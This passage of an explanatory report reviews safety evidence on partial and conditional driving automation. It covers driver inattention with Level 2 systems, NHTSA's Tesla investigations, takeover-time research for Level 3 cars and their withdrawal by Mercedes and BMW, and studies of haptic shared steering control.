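They had also learned how much they could do between reminders. In video from around the first-stage reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points from the first week to the fourth. Time spent looking away from the road (other than at the car's screen) rose by 9 points, and so did time spent on activities unrelated to driving. Once a reminder stopped, drivers who let go of the wheel did so about a second sooner than in the first week. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, blamed the training that such systems give, saying in IIHS's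 *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that drivers would learn that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds".

Mueller and colleagues took a more positive view of the same learning, reasoning that if drivers adapt so readily to the rules, stricter rules could produce safer habits. They suggested starting reminders earlier and escalating them faster. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, which fits this idea, but one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, and three drivers tried to turn Autopilot back on after being locked out.

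The reminders had flaws. In about half of the first-stage cases with usable video, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough for the sensor to detect. Some drivers used a knee instead of a hand to stop the reminders. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time just before a reminder but 56% of the time while the message was on the screen, because they were looking at the screen. The study covers only each reminder and the ten seconds before and after it, so it does not show how attentive drivers were over whole trips.

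A camera that follows the driver's eyes avoids some of these problems. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* describes tests in which engineers blocked the camera, hid the driver's face, had the driver look down, and, for hands-free systems, had the driver hold a foam block the size of a phone. No system did well in every category, but at least one did well in each. Fortune (2024) reported that Ford disagreed with the findings, and that BMW's own tests had shown no clear advantage from turning on the camera in its hands-on system. Even a good camera shows only where a driver is looking, and a person can look at the road while thinking about something else.

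### The investigations of Tesla

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has examined whether Tesla's safeguards work in practice. In June 2022 it moved an inquiry into Autopilot to the final stage, as Krisher (2022) reported in *An investigation into 16 Tesla 'Autopilot' car crashes just got more serious*. The cars under investigation had hit parked emergency vehicles or trucks with warning signs, which an attentive driver would normally see in good time. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and strengthened the reminders to drivers through a software update.

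NHTSA found that Tesla's features did too little to keep drivers engaged, according to the news article *Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving linked to hundreds of crashes*. The agency closed the investigation in April 2024 but opened another into whether the recall had solved the problem, because updated cars had also crashed.

More recent investigations concern Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a more capable Tesla system that still requires constant driver supervision. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as sun glare or airborne dust. FSD relies on cameras alone, and Tesla had added software to detect when visibility was too poor for them. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software either did not detect the problem or did not alert the driver until immediately before the collision.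 In the additional crashes NHTSA found in Tesla's records, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

These failures were silent or nearly so. Better driver monitoring might have kept the driver's eyes on the road, but it would not have helped the cameras detect the vehicle ahead, and the driver would still have had to realise, without a warning, that the car had missed it. Tesla's own analysis found that an updated version of the detection software might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA has raised a concern but has not yet established a defect. It has moved the case to an engineering analysis of 3.2 million cars, a step it must take before it can seek a recall, as Chakraborty (2026) explains in *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*.

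In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into FSD cars that broke traffic laws, for example by running red lights. It began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆"完全自动驾驶"特斯拉汽车* (2026). In six of the crashes, the car entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. A supervising driver has reason to wait because the car usually stops by itself, but by the time it is clear that the car will not stop, there may be little room left to brake.

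Driver inattention also remains a concern. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that a Democratic member of the House of Representatives asked the regulator in September 2026 to act on misuse of Autopilot and FSD. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026), which covers a June 2026 crash that killed a 76-year-old woman in her home in Texas, reports that NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes in which it suspected that driver assistance was in use. These cases are strong evidence that reminders and monitoring are not always enough, but they do not show how often those measures fail, because nobody knows how many dangerous situations attentive drivers prevented.

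### From attention to crash risk

A distracted driver in a partly automated car is not necessarily more likely to crash than an attentive driver in an ordinary one. Suppose the automation mishandles *h* dangerous situations per million miles and the driver fails to correct a share *m* of them. The crash rate is then

crashes per million miles = *h* × *m*

With *h* = 10 and *m* = 5%, the rate is 0.5. If a better system reduces *h* to 1 but its driver is less attentive, so that *m* rises to 20%, the rate falls to 0.2. The filming studies suggest that *m* may rise as people get used to automation, and the investigations show that *h* is not zero. Neither gives the product of *h* and *m*, which has to come from crash records.

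Tesla says its records show a large benefit. Its finance chief reportedly said that a car using FSD was "10x safer" than one driven by a person, and Elon Musk, its chief executive, displayed a chart claiming "85% less crashes". Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal disputed these figures in a letter to NHTSA published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), which relies heavily on an investigation by Reuters. They made four main objections:

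- Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but compared them with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, which include many milder ones.
- It compared its cars with the whole US fleet, which is older and has fewer safety features.
- It attributed a crash to FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of the impact, whereas NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds.
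- Its data came from automatic transmissions, which a severe crash can prevent.

The senators are critics of Tesla, but their first two objections are sound because both choices would make FSD look safer than it is. The third is less clear-cut. A five-second window can miss crashes in which FSD created the danger and the driver took over too late, but a 30-second window can include crashes that the driver caused alone.

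Road type can distort such comparisons just as badly. Suppose every car has one crash per million miles on motorways and four on other roads, and the automation makes no difference. If drivers do 90% of their automated miles on motorways, the automated rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 crashes per million miles. If they do a third of their manual miles there, roughly the US average for all driving, the manual rate is 3.0. The automated rate is 57% lower only because drivers used the automation mostly on motorways. Weather, time of day and the driver's age can distort comparisons in the same way. A fair comparison needs similar cars and drivers on similar roads, with the same definition of a crash.

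Outsiders cannot make that comparison for FSD, because NHTSA does not require manufacturers to report how many miles their systems drive. NHTSA also thinks limitations in Tesla's internal data may have led to under-reporting of crashes in the agency's visibility investigation. Even a fair comparison would measure the car and its supervisor together, so a low crash rate might mean that the software rarely makes mistakes or that drivers are good at correcting them. Only the first would justify letting drivers look away.

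Independent crash data are less favourable than Tesla's. IIHS (2024) summarised research on insurance claims and crash records and found little evidence that partial automation prevents collisions. The clearest results came from BMW and Nissan cars that had been on the road for several years, and Harkey compared the technology to "power windows or heated seats". This does not show that partial automation is harmful, and those older systems were less capable than FSD is now. But the same cars often have automatic emergency braking, which does reduce crashes and does not need the driver to supervise it.

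## Takeover studies and the withdrawal of Level 3 cars

Drivers of Level 2 cars often fail to keep watching the road. Level 3 cars let drivers look away until the car requests a takeover, so safety depends on how much warning the car can give and how quickly and how well people can return to driving. Researchers have studied takeovers mainly in driving simulators, because staging emergencies on real roads would be dangerous. Mercedes-Benz and BMW, the only brands that sold Level 3 systems in Germany, withdrew them in 2026.

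### From the request to stable control

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 120 km/h on a motorway while its driver plays a game on a tablet. The car detects an accident blocking its lane, sounds a tone and displays an icon. The driver hears the tone, looks up and works out where the danger is and what the surrounding traffic is doing. The driver then chooses between braking and changing lanes, puts down the tablet, moves hands and feet to the controls and starts to brake or steer. Some of these stages overlap, since people can reach for the wheel while still looking around.

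To distinguish deliberate inputs from accidental touches, many experimenters measure takeover time up to the moment when the steering wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10%. The driver still has to complete the manoeuvre and steady the car after that.

A driver who only brakes has to start well before the time budget runs out. A car that slows from speed *v* at a steady rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop, which it would otherwise cover in *v*/2*a* seconds. The latest moment to start braking, counted from the request, is therefore

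time budget − *v*/2*a*

At 120 km/h (33.3 m/s), with hard braking of 8 m/s², *v*/2*a* is 2.1 seconds. The driver has to start braking within 2.9 seconds if the time budget is five seconds, or within 4.9 seconds if it is seven. Changing lanes may leave more time, but only if the next lane is free.

### Five seconds or seven

Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *Take over!*, compared takeover time budgets of five and seven seconds in a BMW simulator. Thirty-two BMW employees rode at 120 km/h in a car that drove itself while working on a visually demanding task on a tablet or a screen in the centre console. The researchers told them that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it requested a takeover. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved away to reveal an accident, and the car requested a takeover at the same moment. Half the participants had five seconds before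 they would hit the crashed vehicles, and half had seven. The lane to their left was free. A comparison group drove the same route by hand and received no alert.

| | 5-second budget | 7-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed after automated driving | 15 | 13 |
| Mean time to first braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| Mean time to first steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Mean peak acceleration after automated driving | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
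| Mean peak acceleration in manual driving | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Peak acceleration combines braking and cornering, so a high value means a rough manoeuvre. People who took over from the automation reached values two to three times as high as people who had been driving all along. Of those given five seconds to take over, three either stopped completely without needing to or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both groups, only a minority of those who changed lanes looked over their shoulder first. Their blind spots were empty, but on a real motorway another vehicle might have been there.

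The participants spent about one of the two extra seconds deciding before they braked, which left them about one more second to finish the manoeuvre. Gold and colleagues concluded that less time made reactions faster but generally worse. However, peak acceleration did not differ statistically significantly between the two time budgets, whereas both groups differed significantly from the manual drivers. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people handle the car roughly when they take over after looking away than that two more seconds solve the problem. The manual comparison groups had only five and eight people.

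### What 129 experiments found

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with a total of 4,556 participants. These gave 520 average takeover times, one for each experimental condition, and the overall average was 2.72 seconds. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown.

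The 2.72 seconds is an average that counts each condition equally, however many people were in it. In 295 of the 520 conditions, drivers faced a collision within about eight seconds or were told to react as fast as possible. The average therefore depends heavily on which situations researchers chose to test, and would be a poor estimate of how long an ordinary driver takes to respond on an ordinary trip.

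To separate the influences, Zhang and colleagues fitted a model of the form

ln(takeover time) = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

where each *x* is 1 if a condition has a certain feature and 0 if it does not. Because the model uses the logarithm of the time, each feature multiplies the predicted time instead of adding a fixed number of seconds. The baseline case is a Level 3 or higher car with an audible alert and high urgency. The driver is doing a visual task without holding a device and doesn't have to allow for other traffic.

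| Change to the baseline | Predicted mean takeover time | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.15 s | 1.00 |
| Medium urgency | 2.75 s | 1.28 |
| Low urgency | 3.43 s | 1.59 |
| Driver holds a device | 2.71 s | 1.26 |
| Other traffic affects the choice | 2.58 s | 1.20 |
| Alert has no sound | 2.66 s | 1.24 |
| Alert also vibrates | 1.80 s | 0.84 |
| No visual task | 1.95 s | 0.91 |
| Level 2 car | 1.62 s | 0.75 |

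For a driver who is holding a phone and also has to allow for other traffic, the model predicts 2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20, or about 3.2 seconds.

Some of these features tend to occur together. For example, experiments on Level 3 cars often give drivers more time than experiments on Level 2 cars. Comparisons within a single experiment are better evidence of cause, because the experimenter changes only one thing. In these comparisons, a handheld device added 1.33 seconds on average, more than twice as much as in the model. Replacing a purely visual alert with a sound or a vibration saved 1.41 seconds, though only a few experiments tested this. People doing a visual task may miss an icon. Zhang and colleagues expected little further gain from new kinds of alert and recommended banning handheld activities wherever a takeover could be urgent.

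Practice also had a large effect, with people responding a second faster the second time they had to take over. In 92 of the 129 experiments, each participant experienced more than one condition, so many of the published times come from people who had recently practised taking over. Owners of reliable Level 3 cars will seldom have had that practice.

Age made no consistent difference to takeover times, although people process information more slowly as they get older. Older drivers may compensate by driving more cautiously or becoming less absorbed in other tasks. Zhang and colleagues also suggested that takeover times largely reflect how urgently people feel they must act, which would help explain the effect of the time budget.

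### Why more time leads to slower takeovers

Drivers took 1.35 seconds longer on average to take over when experimenters gave them a long time budget rather than a short one. Summala's earlier work on braking in ordinary cars had distinguished drivers' ability to react quickly from their motivation to do so. A driver with 20 seconds may be just as capable of reacting quickly as one with less time, but has no reason to grab the wheel in two seconds and can first check the mirrors, put down a phone and adjust the seat. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, cites a review in which drivers without time pressure took between 2.1 and 3.5 seconds longer, depending on what else they were doing.

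Part of the pattern may come from how researchers calculate averages. With a five-second budget, a study cannot record an eight-second takeover, because the car reaches the obstacle first. Zhang and colleagues note that some drivers did not react at all and were left out of the averages. A short budget makes drivers hurry, but it also removes the slowest cases from the data.

Several experiments found that drivers under time pressure or a heavy mental workload took over quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Zhang and colleagues concluded that designers should give drivers more warning, for example with longer-range sensors, rather than simply aim for a low average takeover time.

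### Drivers slower than the average

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on takeover times, time budgets and outcomes. They found no takeover time that designers could use for every driver and situation. They also stress that takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses, so a time budget that suits the average driver may be too short for many others.

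One set of results in their review, which Körber and colleagues published in 2016, shows how large this group can be. Young drivers who were talking on the phone took over in dense traffic with a seven-second budget. Their mean takeover time, *m*, was 3.66 seconds, with a standard deviation, *s*, of 1.24 seconds. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, has the right kind of tail. Its two parameters are

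*σ*² = ln(1 + *s*²/*m*²) = ln(1 + 1.24²/3.66²) = 0.109, so *σ* = 0.330

*μ* = ln(*m*) − *σ*²/2 = 1.297 − 0.054 = 1.243

The share of drivers who take longer than *t* seconds is the area under a standard bell curve above *z* = (ln *t* − *μ*)/*σ*.

| Time since the request | *z* | Share of drivers who have not yet responded |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | (1.609 − 1.243)/0.330 = 1.11 | 13% |
| 7 seconds | (1.946 − 1.243)/0.330 = 2.13 | 1.7% |

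These percentages are not crash rates. The drivers in the experiment had seven seconds. With only five, they would probably have hurried, so fewer than 13% might have missed the deadline. Responding within the time budget also does not guarantee safety. By the braking calculation above, a driver with seven seconds at 120 km/h has to start braking within 4.9 seconds to stop in time. Under the same lognormal model, about 14% of drivers would start later and would have to change lanes or hit the obstacle at reduced speed.

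The estimate for the slowest drivers also depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation puts 14% of drivers above five seconds, almost the same as before, but only 0.4% above seven. An experiment with a few dozen people is too small to show which figure is more accurate. Calculating a crash rate would also require knowing how often cars request a takeover, how often there is really something to hit, and what the car does if nobody responds.

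Zhang and colleagues warned against using their data to estimate the likelihood of a crash or to set a general time budget, because crashes may come from extreme cases such as a sleeping driver. Even simulator studies provide little direct evidence on crashes. *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 36 of them and found that only eight reported how often participants crashed.

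### Recovery after the first input

The rough manoeuvres and missing shoulder checks in Gold and colleagues' experiment suggest that many people make their first input before they have full control of the car or know what is happening around it. Liang and colleagues cite that experiment as a sign that seven seconds, the time researchers commonly give distracted drivers to take over, may be too short.

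Other studies have looked at how much time drivers need after they respond. Li and colleagues compared gaps of three, four, five and six seconds between the takeover and the car's limit. Four seconds was the shortest gap that kept the collision rate within the researchers' preset maximum. Liang and colleagues compared the time budgets recommended in various studies with the takeover times those studies measured. On average, drivers made their first input after 2.65 seconds and the recommended budgets left another 6.0 seconds, which implies that drivers need more than twice as long after the first input as before it. This evidence about recovery is indirect because the studies used different standards for an acceptable takeover. Some judged collisions or steering, while others asked people what they preferred.

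### From simulators to roads

Nearly all this evidence comes from simulators. Only five of the 129 experiments that Zhang and colleagues analysed used a real car. People in a simulator know they cannot get hurt, so they may respond more slowly than they would on a road. But like pilots in a simulator, they may also expect trouble, which would make them respond faster.

The available road data show shorter times. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from figures that Favarò and others had gathered on 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers. This is less than half the average in Zhang and colleagues' analysis. The manufacturers' own averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. A simple average of the four would be at least 1.40 seconds, so the 1.14 figure must give more weight to manufacturers with more takeovers, and it mostly reflects those with shorter takeover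 times.

The gap could have causes other than the simulators. Drivers in the manufacturers' cars may have been watching the road, whereas drivers in 377 of the 520 experimental conditions had another task. The takeovers may also have differed in urgency. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the realism of the simulator had no significant effect on takeover time. Simulator results are probably more reliable for identifying what slows drivers down or speeds them up than for setting the exact number of seconds a car should allow.

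### Adapting the time budget

Since no single budget suits every driver, Liang and colleagues propose that the car should predict how long the driver will need and add a margin:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer gives the driver time to complete the manoeuvre and allows for errors in the prediction. The car could use information about traffic, the driver's hands and posture, and where the driver is looking. Someone watching a film on a tablet held in both hands would then get an earlier request than someone looking at the road.

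The proposal is sensible, but the car has to make its prediction before the request, and some of the inputs are unproven. In one passage, Liang and colleagues call measures of visual attention ready for use, but in their comparison of inputs they list them as "emerging". Movement easily disturbs heart rate and similar signals. A wrong prediction could also do harm, because a car that overestimated its driver's readiness would ask too late.

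Liang and colleagues also think a time budget can be too long. They propose an inverted U, in which outcomes improve as the budget grows and then slowly get worse. Drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm, or find the wait inconvenient. The rising part of the curve has good support, but the falling part is mostly a hypothesis, and the studies disagree about where it begins. One found seven seconds too long at 80 km/h, while another found that older people preferred 45 seconds to 15.

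The car's sensors set a firmer limit on how much notice the driver gets, because predictions about the driver cannot add time if the car detects the problem too late. At 120 km/h, a car has to detect a problem 233 metres ahead to give seven seconds' notice and 333 metres ahead to give ten.

The car can gain time by slowing down when it issues the takeover request. If it brakes at a rate *a* from a speed *v*, it travels *vt* − ½*at*² in *t* seconds. With gentle braking of 2 m/s², a car that starts at 120 km/h takes ten seconds to cover those 233 metres instead of seven, and reaches the obstacle at 48 km/h. This gives every driver three more seconds without predicting anything, though it could surprise the traffic behind. The switch from automation to driver is still abrupt, but continuous steering assistance could soften it.

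### Mercedes-Benz and BMW drop Level 3

Mercedes-Benz introduced its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in 2022, and BMW followed with Personal Pilot L3 in March 2024. Both worked on German motorways at up to 60 km/h, which in practice limited them to traffic jams and slow traffic. From the end of 2024, the Mercedes system could drive at up to 95 km/h. According to evmagz, Drive Pilot gave drivers ten seconds to take over. In the United States, it worked only on certain roads in California and Nevada, at up to 40 mph, in clear daylight and behind another vehicle.

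In early 2026 Mercedes and BMW confirmed they would leave Level 3 out of the revised versions of their large saloons. heise's *BMW removes Level 3 from 7 Series* reports that BMW had charged €6,000 for the option, and that the company cited limited benefit to customers and a lack of demand. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* adds that the technology required expensive lidar sensors but worked in few situations.

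Mercedes representatives told WardsAuto that they had reconsidered the system's value to customers and the difficulty of certifying it state by state in the United States. In *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, Jacobs quotes a spokesperson as saying, "We don't want to offer a system which, customer-wise, doesn't have much benefits". American drivers had to buy the hardware and then pay $2,500 a year. Mercedes had also ended its contract with its lidar supplier, Luminar, which later declared bankruptcy.

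None of these reasons concerns drivers who took over too late or badly, so the withdrawals are not evidence that handovers failed. The difficulty of handovers may have contributed indirectly. Soares and colleagues describe low speed limits as one way manufacturers tried to keep Level 3 reasonably safe. Braking at 8 m/s², a car needs about 69 metres to stop from 120 km/h but only 17 metres from 60 km/h, so a late takeover is less dangerous at low speed. But these limits also made the systems useless for most motorway driving. However, the companies did not give this explanation, and regulation and the cost of sensors also restricted what they could sell.

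Both companies now offer Level 2 systems that work in more places but require constant supervision. BMW's replacement lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h and is likely to cost about €1,450. DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* describes a similar Mercedes system for speeds of up to 85 mph. Customers get more automated driving for less money, but they are no longer allowed to look away from the road or assured of a timely request to take over.

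Mercedes told WardsAuto that it was still developing a Level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 mph, or about 130 km/h. To give the driver ten seconds' notice at that speed without slowing down, the car would have to detect situations it can't handle about 360 metres ahead.

### Approvals and plans elsewhere

While the German companies were withdrawing their systems, China was starting to approve Level 3 cars. In December 2025 its industry ministry conditionally approved models from Changan and BAIC, and a second round of pilots was under way by October 2026, according to 经济参考报's *L3准入试点扩容 多要素推动自动驾驶商业化落地* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese smart cars accelerate from test track to commercial competition* (2026) reports that BAIC's pilot fleet had driven more than 150,000 km by mid-October. These cars use designated routes, including an airport expressway in Beijing.

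That distance is too short to show much about safety. Even if the fleet had no crashes in 150,000 km, that would show with 95% confidence only that its crash rate is below about one per 50,000 km. Xinhua also gives no figures for how often the cars requested a takeover or how drivers responded.

Other companies are still testing. Volkswagen has a permit for trials in Hefei, China, and wants its technology to be ready in 2027, but the permit does not allow it to sell Level 3 cars (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). BYD announced in December 2026 that it had permission to test at up to 120 km/h. One of its executives has said that commercial use could begin in 2028 (TechNode, 2026, *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h*). In the United States, General Motors plans to offer a system that lets drivers take their eyes off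 the road, starting with the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*).

China has also set rules for the handover in a mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 cars, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026). 唐 (2026) explains in *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标* that a Level 3 car will have to check that the driver is in the seat, belted and able to take over. The car must judge this ability from at least two signs, such as closed eyes or a lowered head, and may take up to 30 seconds for each assessment. That is three times the ten seconds Drive Pilot allowed for a takeover, so a driver could fall asleep and receive an urgent request before the car had detected the problem.

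The standard also specifies that, in a minimal-risk manoeuvre, a Level 3 car should aim to move to the side of the road and stop safely without obstructing traffic. A car that can do this reliably does not need a time budget long enough for its slowest driver. But the manoeuvre takes time and space, and a car that has just lost a sensor or met an obstacle it cannot handle may not have enough of either.

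## Haptic shared control in place of all-or-nothing handover

A Level 3 car that slows down during a takeover gives its driver more time, but control still passes to the driver all at once. Researchers call the usual arrangement, in which either the person or the automation has control, traded control. In shared control, the person and the automation act on the same control at the same time, so neither has to stop steering before the other starts. Haptic shared control works through touch. A motor turns the steering wheel towards an angle the automation has calculated, and the driver feels the push and either goes along with it or resists it.

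Many driver-assistance systems switch off when the driver overrides them. *Haptics based multi-level collaborative steering control for automated driving* suggests that this gives drivers the impression that automation can replace them, which may encourage them to disengage from driving. With shared control, drivers can correct the automation without losing its help.

### From horse riding to the steering wheel

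*The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction*, a NASA report by Flemisch, Adams and colleagues (2003), compared a highly automated vehicle to a horse. A horse can avoid danger without instruction, but a rider who wants a particular route can take a firmer hold of the reins. Goodrich and others later used this comparison to build two settings into a flight simulator. With "loose reins", the automation held the control stick firmly near the position it had chosen, and the pilot felt what it was doing. With "tight reins", the automation held the stick more weakly and the pilot had most of the authority. A pilot could change from loose to tight reins by pushing the stick firmly for long enough.

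Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, turned the idea into four design rules. The person should always remain in control, receive continuous feedback about what the automation can do, interact with it continuously, and perform better or work less as a result. They thought forces on a steering wheel or stick could meet all four requirements if the position of the control still directly determined what the vehicle did. A driver who feels the wheel turn then knows the car is turning. By contrast, the sidesticks on Air France 447 were not linked, so neither pilot could feel the other's inputs.

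An aviation design shows why the position of the control matters. In 2007, de Stigter and others proposed a "haptic flight director" in which the automation steered the aircraft while the pilot kept the stick centred, feeling the automation's commands as disturbances to resist. Abbink and colleagues objected that pilots would find it hard to tell what the automation was doing, and therefore hard to know when to disagree with it.

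Surgical robots use a related technique called virtual fixtures. As the surgeon moves an instrument towards a forbidden region, the controls push back increasingly hard. These forces mark a boundary and leave the surgeon free to move within it, whereas most steering guidance pulls the driver towards a single path.

In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) wrote up a debate they had developed over ten years of lectures. Abbink defended shared control, de Winter attacked it and Petermeijer looked for common ground. De Winter criticized the comparison with horses, pointing out that riding takes considerable skill and injures many people, and that the metaphor does not explain how to build anything.

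### How two forces settle on one angle

The automation first calculates a target steering angle from the road ahead. In the simplest guidance law, the motor then applies a torque (a turning force) in proportion to the gap between the target and the actual angle:

*T* = *K*(*θ*ₐ − *θ*)

*θ*ₐ is the automation's target angle and *θ* is the wheel's actual angle. The wheel behaves as if a spring tied it to the target, and *K* is the spring's stiffness, which Abbink and colleagues call the level of haptic authority. At zero stiffness the driver steers alone, and if the spring is too stiff for the driver to overpower, the car in effect steers itself.

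A driver's arms also behave roughly like a spring, with their own stiffness *K*ₕ and target *θ*ₕ. Leaving aside friction and the wheel's natural tendency to centre itself, the wheel settles where the two torques cancel:

*θ* = (*Kθ*ₐ + *K*ₕ*θ*ₕ)/(*K* + *K*ₕ)

Suppose the guidance aims for 0 degrees to keep the car straight, while the driver has seen debris on the road and aims for 20 degrees. The driver's stiffness is 0.3 newton metres (N·m) per degree.

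| Guidance stiffness | Angle at which the wheel settles | Torque from each side | Torque the driver needs to hold 20° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 N·m per degree | 15° | 1.5 N·m | 2 N·m |
| 0.5 N·m per degree | 7.5° | 3.75 N·m | 10 N·m |

Drivers can gain authority by tensing their arms, without pressing a button. If the driver's stiffness rises to 0.9, the wheel settles at 18 degrees against the weaker guidance. Engineers can also limit the guidance torque. It never exceeded 5 N·m in the experimental system in *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement* (2020), and that limit would halve the effort needed in the table's last case.

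In the same model, to hold the wheel at 20 degrees against the weaker guidance, the driver applies 2 N·m, as if aiming for 26.7 degrees. If the guidance suddenly stops, it no longer opposes this torque, and the wheel swings towards 26.7 degrees until the driver corrects it. Psychologists call such an error an after-effect.

Stiffer guidance keeps the car closer to the target path, which helps when that path is right but makes it harder for the driver to steer away when it is wrong. Some systems vary the stiffness, for example by increasing it as danger grows. *Effect of Adaptive and Fixed Shared Steering Control on Distracted Driver Behavior* (2021) cites an earlier experiment in which drivers had less workload and a lower risk of leaving the lane when the guidance adjusted to their grip than when it was fixed.

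### What guidance improves

Abbink and colleagues report that in a 2005 study by Griffiths and Gillespie, steering guidance improved lane following by at least 30% and cut the demand on drivers' vision by about 29%. But when there were obstacles in the lane, drivers with guidance hit more of them than drivers without it, because the guidance still steered toward the middle of the lane.

Haptic guidance can help drivers avoid obstacles if engineers design it to do so. Della Penna and others reduced the steering wheel's stiffness around the angle that would steer the car into the obstacle. In very urgent cases they made the stiffness negative, so that the wheel pushed away from that angle. The driver chose whether to go left or right, and the guidance then helped complete the manoeuvre. In a simulator, drivers crashed less often with the guidance than without it and responded at least 100 milliseconds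 sooner. In another experiment, which *Buzz Buzz* (2026) summarises, Mulder and Abbink gave drivers 1.4 seconds before contact. The hit rate was 15.2% with shared control and 21.2% with manual steering.

In everyday driving the gains can be small, and drivers may offset them by taking more risk. De Winter and colleagues cite a 2017 simulator study by Melman and others in which guidance reduced the average distance from the lane centre on a narrow road from 8.7 to 7.4 centimetres. Drivers also went faster with guidance, at 113.3 km/h instead of 105.7, which adds about 15% to the stopping distance at the same rate of braking. Melman and others prevented the increase in speed by weakening the guidance above a threshold speed.

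### Continuous help or help only when needed

Such comparisons do not show what drivers do when the help stops. In 2011, de Winter and Dodou, in *Preparing drivers for dangerous situations*, argued that this matters more for safety than accuracy on a clear road does. They warned that drivers might fight the guidance in an emergency, rely on it too much, lose the skill of steering by sight alone and make steering errors when the guidance cut out. They suspected that overreliance would be worse than with full automation, where the driver's job is clearly to monitor. Shared control encourages people to give way to the forces on the wheel.

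Their evidence came mainly from research on learning movements. According to the guidance hypothesis, extra feedback improves performance while people have it but leaves them worse off once it is gone. In a 1994 experiment by Winstein and others, people learned to move a lever to a target they could not see. One group had a physical block at the target on 83% of practice trials. The other had it on 50% of trials at first and 16% by the end. Both groups were accurate with the block, but without it the group that had used it more did worse, especially after a night's sleep. This is weaker evidence about experienced drivers, who already know how to steer and can push through the guidance.

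De Winter and Dodou recommended bandwidth feedback, which starts only when the person strays beyond a set limit. They cited a study in which people learned to steer a simulated vehicle better when guided only as needed. More recently, *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025) applied shared control to teaching race driving in a simulator study with 48 people.

Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter compared continuous and bandwidth guidance in 2015. They had 32 people drive a simulated car at a constant 100 km/h, both unaided and with four kinds of guidance. One kind acted only when the car was heading more than half a metre from the lane centre. Another started at the same limit but guided the car almost back to the centre. The other two acted continuously, one twice as strongly as the other. Near the end of each drive, the guidance cut out without warning 1.5 seconds before a bend.

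| Guidance | Average distance from lane centre | Greatest distance in a comparable earlier bend | Greatest distance in the bend after guidance stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 m | 0.44 m | 0.46 m |
| Bandwidth | 0.21 m | 0.42 m | 0.46 m |
| Bandwidth, returning to centre | 0.19 m | 0.37 m | 0.48 m |
| Continuous | 0.16 m | 0.34 m | 0.56 m |
| Strong continuous | 0.14 m | 0.27 m | 0.68 m |

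Drivers steered better with stronger, more continuous guidance, but worse just after losing it. In the last bend, drivers who had lost strong continuous guidance strayed significantly further than those who had driven by hand or with bandwidth guidance. The after-effects were brief, and bandwidth guidance was as effective as continuous guidance at preventing large errors. These results support de Winter and Dodou's advice if the main aim is to keep cars in their lanes.

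Bandwidth guidance had drawbacks too. The simple version was active for so little of the drive that most people could not tell when it had failed, whereas they usually noticed the loss of continuous guidance. A constantly present force can therefore make a failure easier to notice, as Abbink and colleagues had hoped. People also found the simple version less satisfying than the weaker continuous guidance.

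The experiment gives less support to the idea that shared control keeps everyone engaged. Under strong guidance, some drivers resisted the wheel while others almost let go. Letting go would have had little effect on accuracy, because the guidance alone would have kept the car an average of 0.16 metres from the centre, closer than people managed by hand. With both kinds of continuous guidance, drivers who had resisted before the failure tended to drift further towards the inside of the bend afterwards, which fits the spring model.

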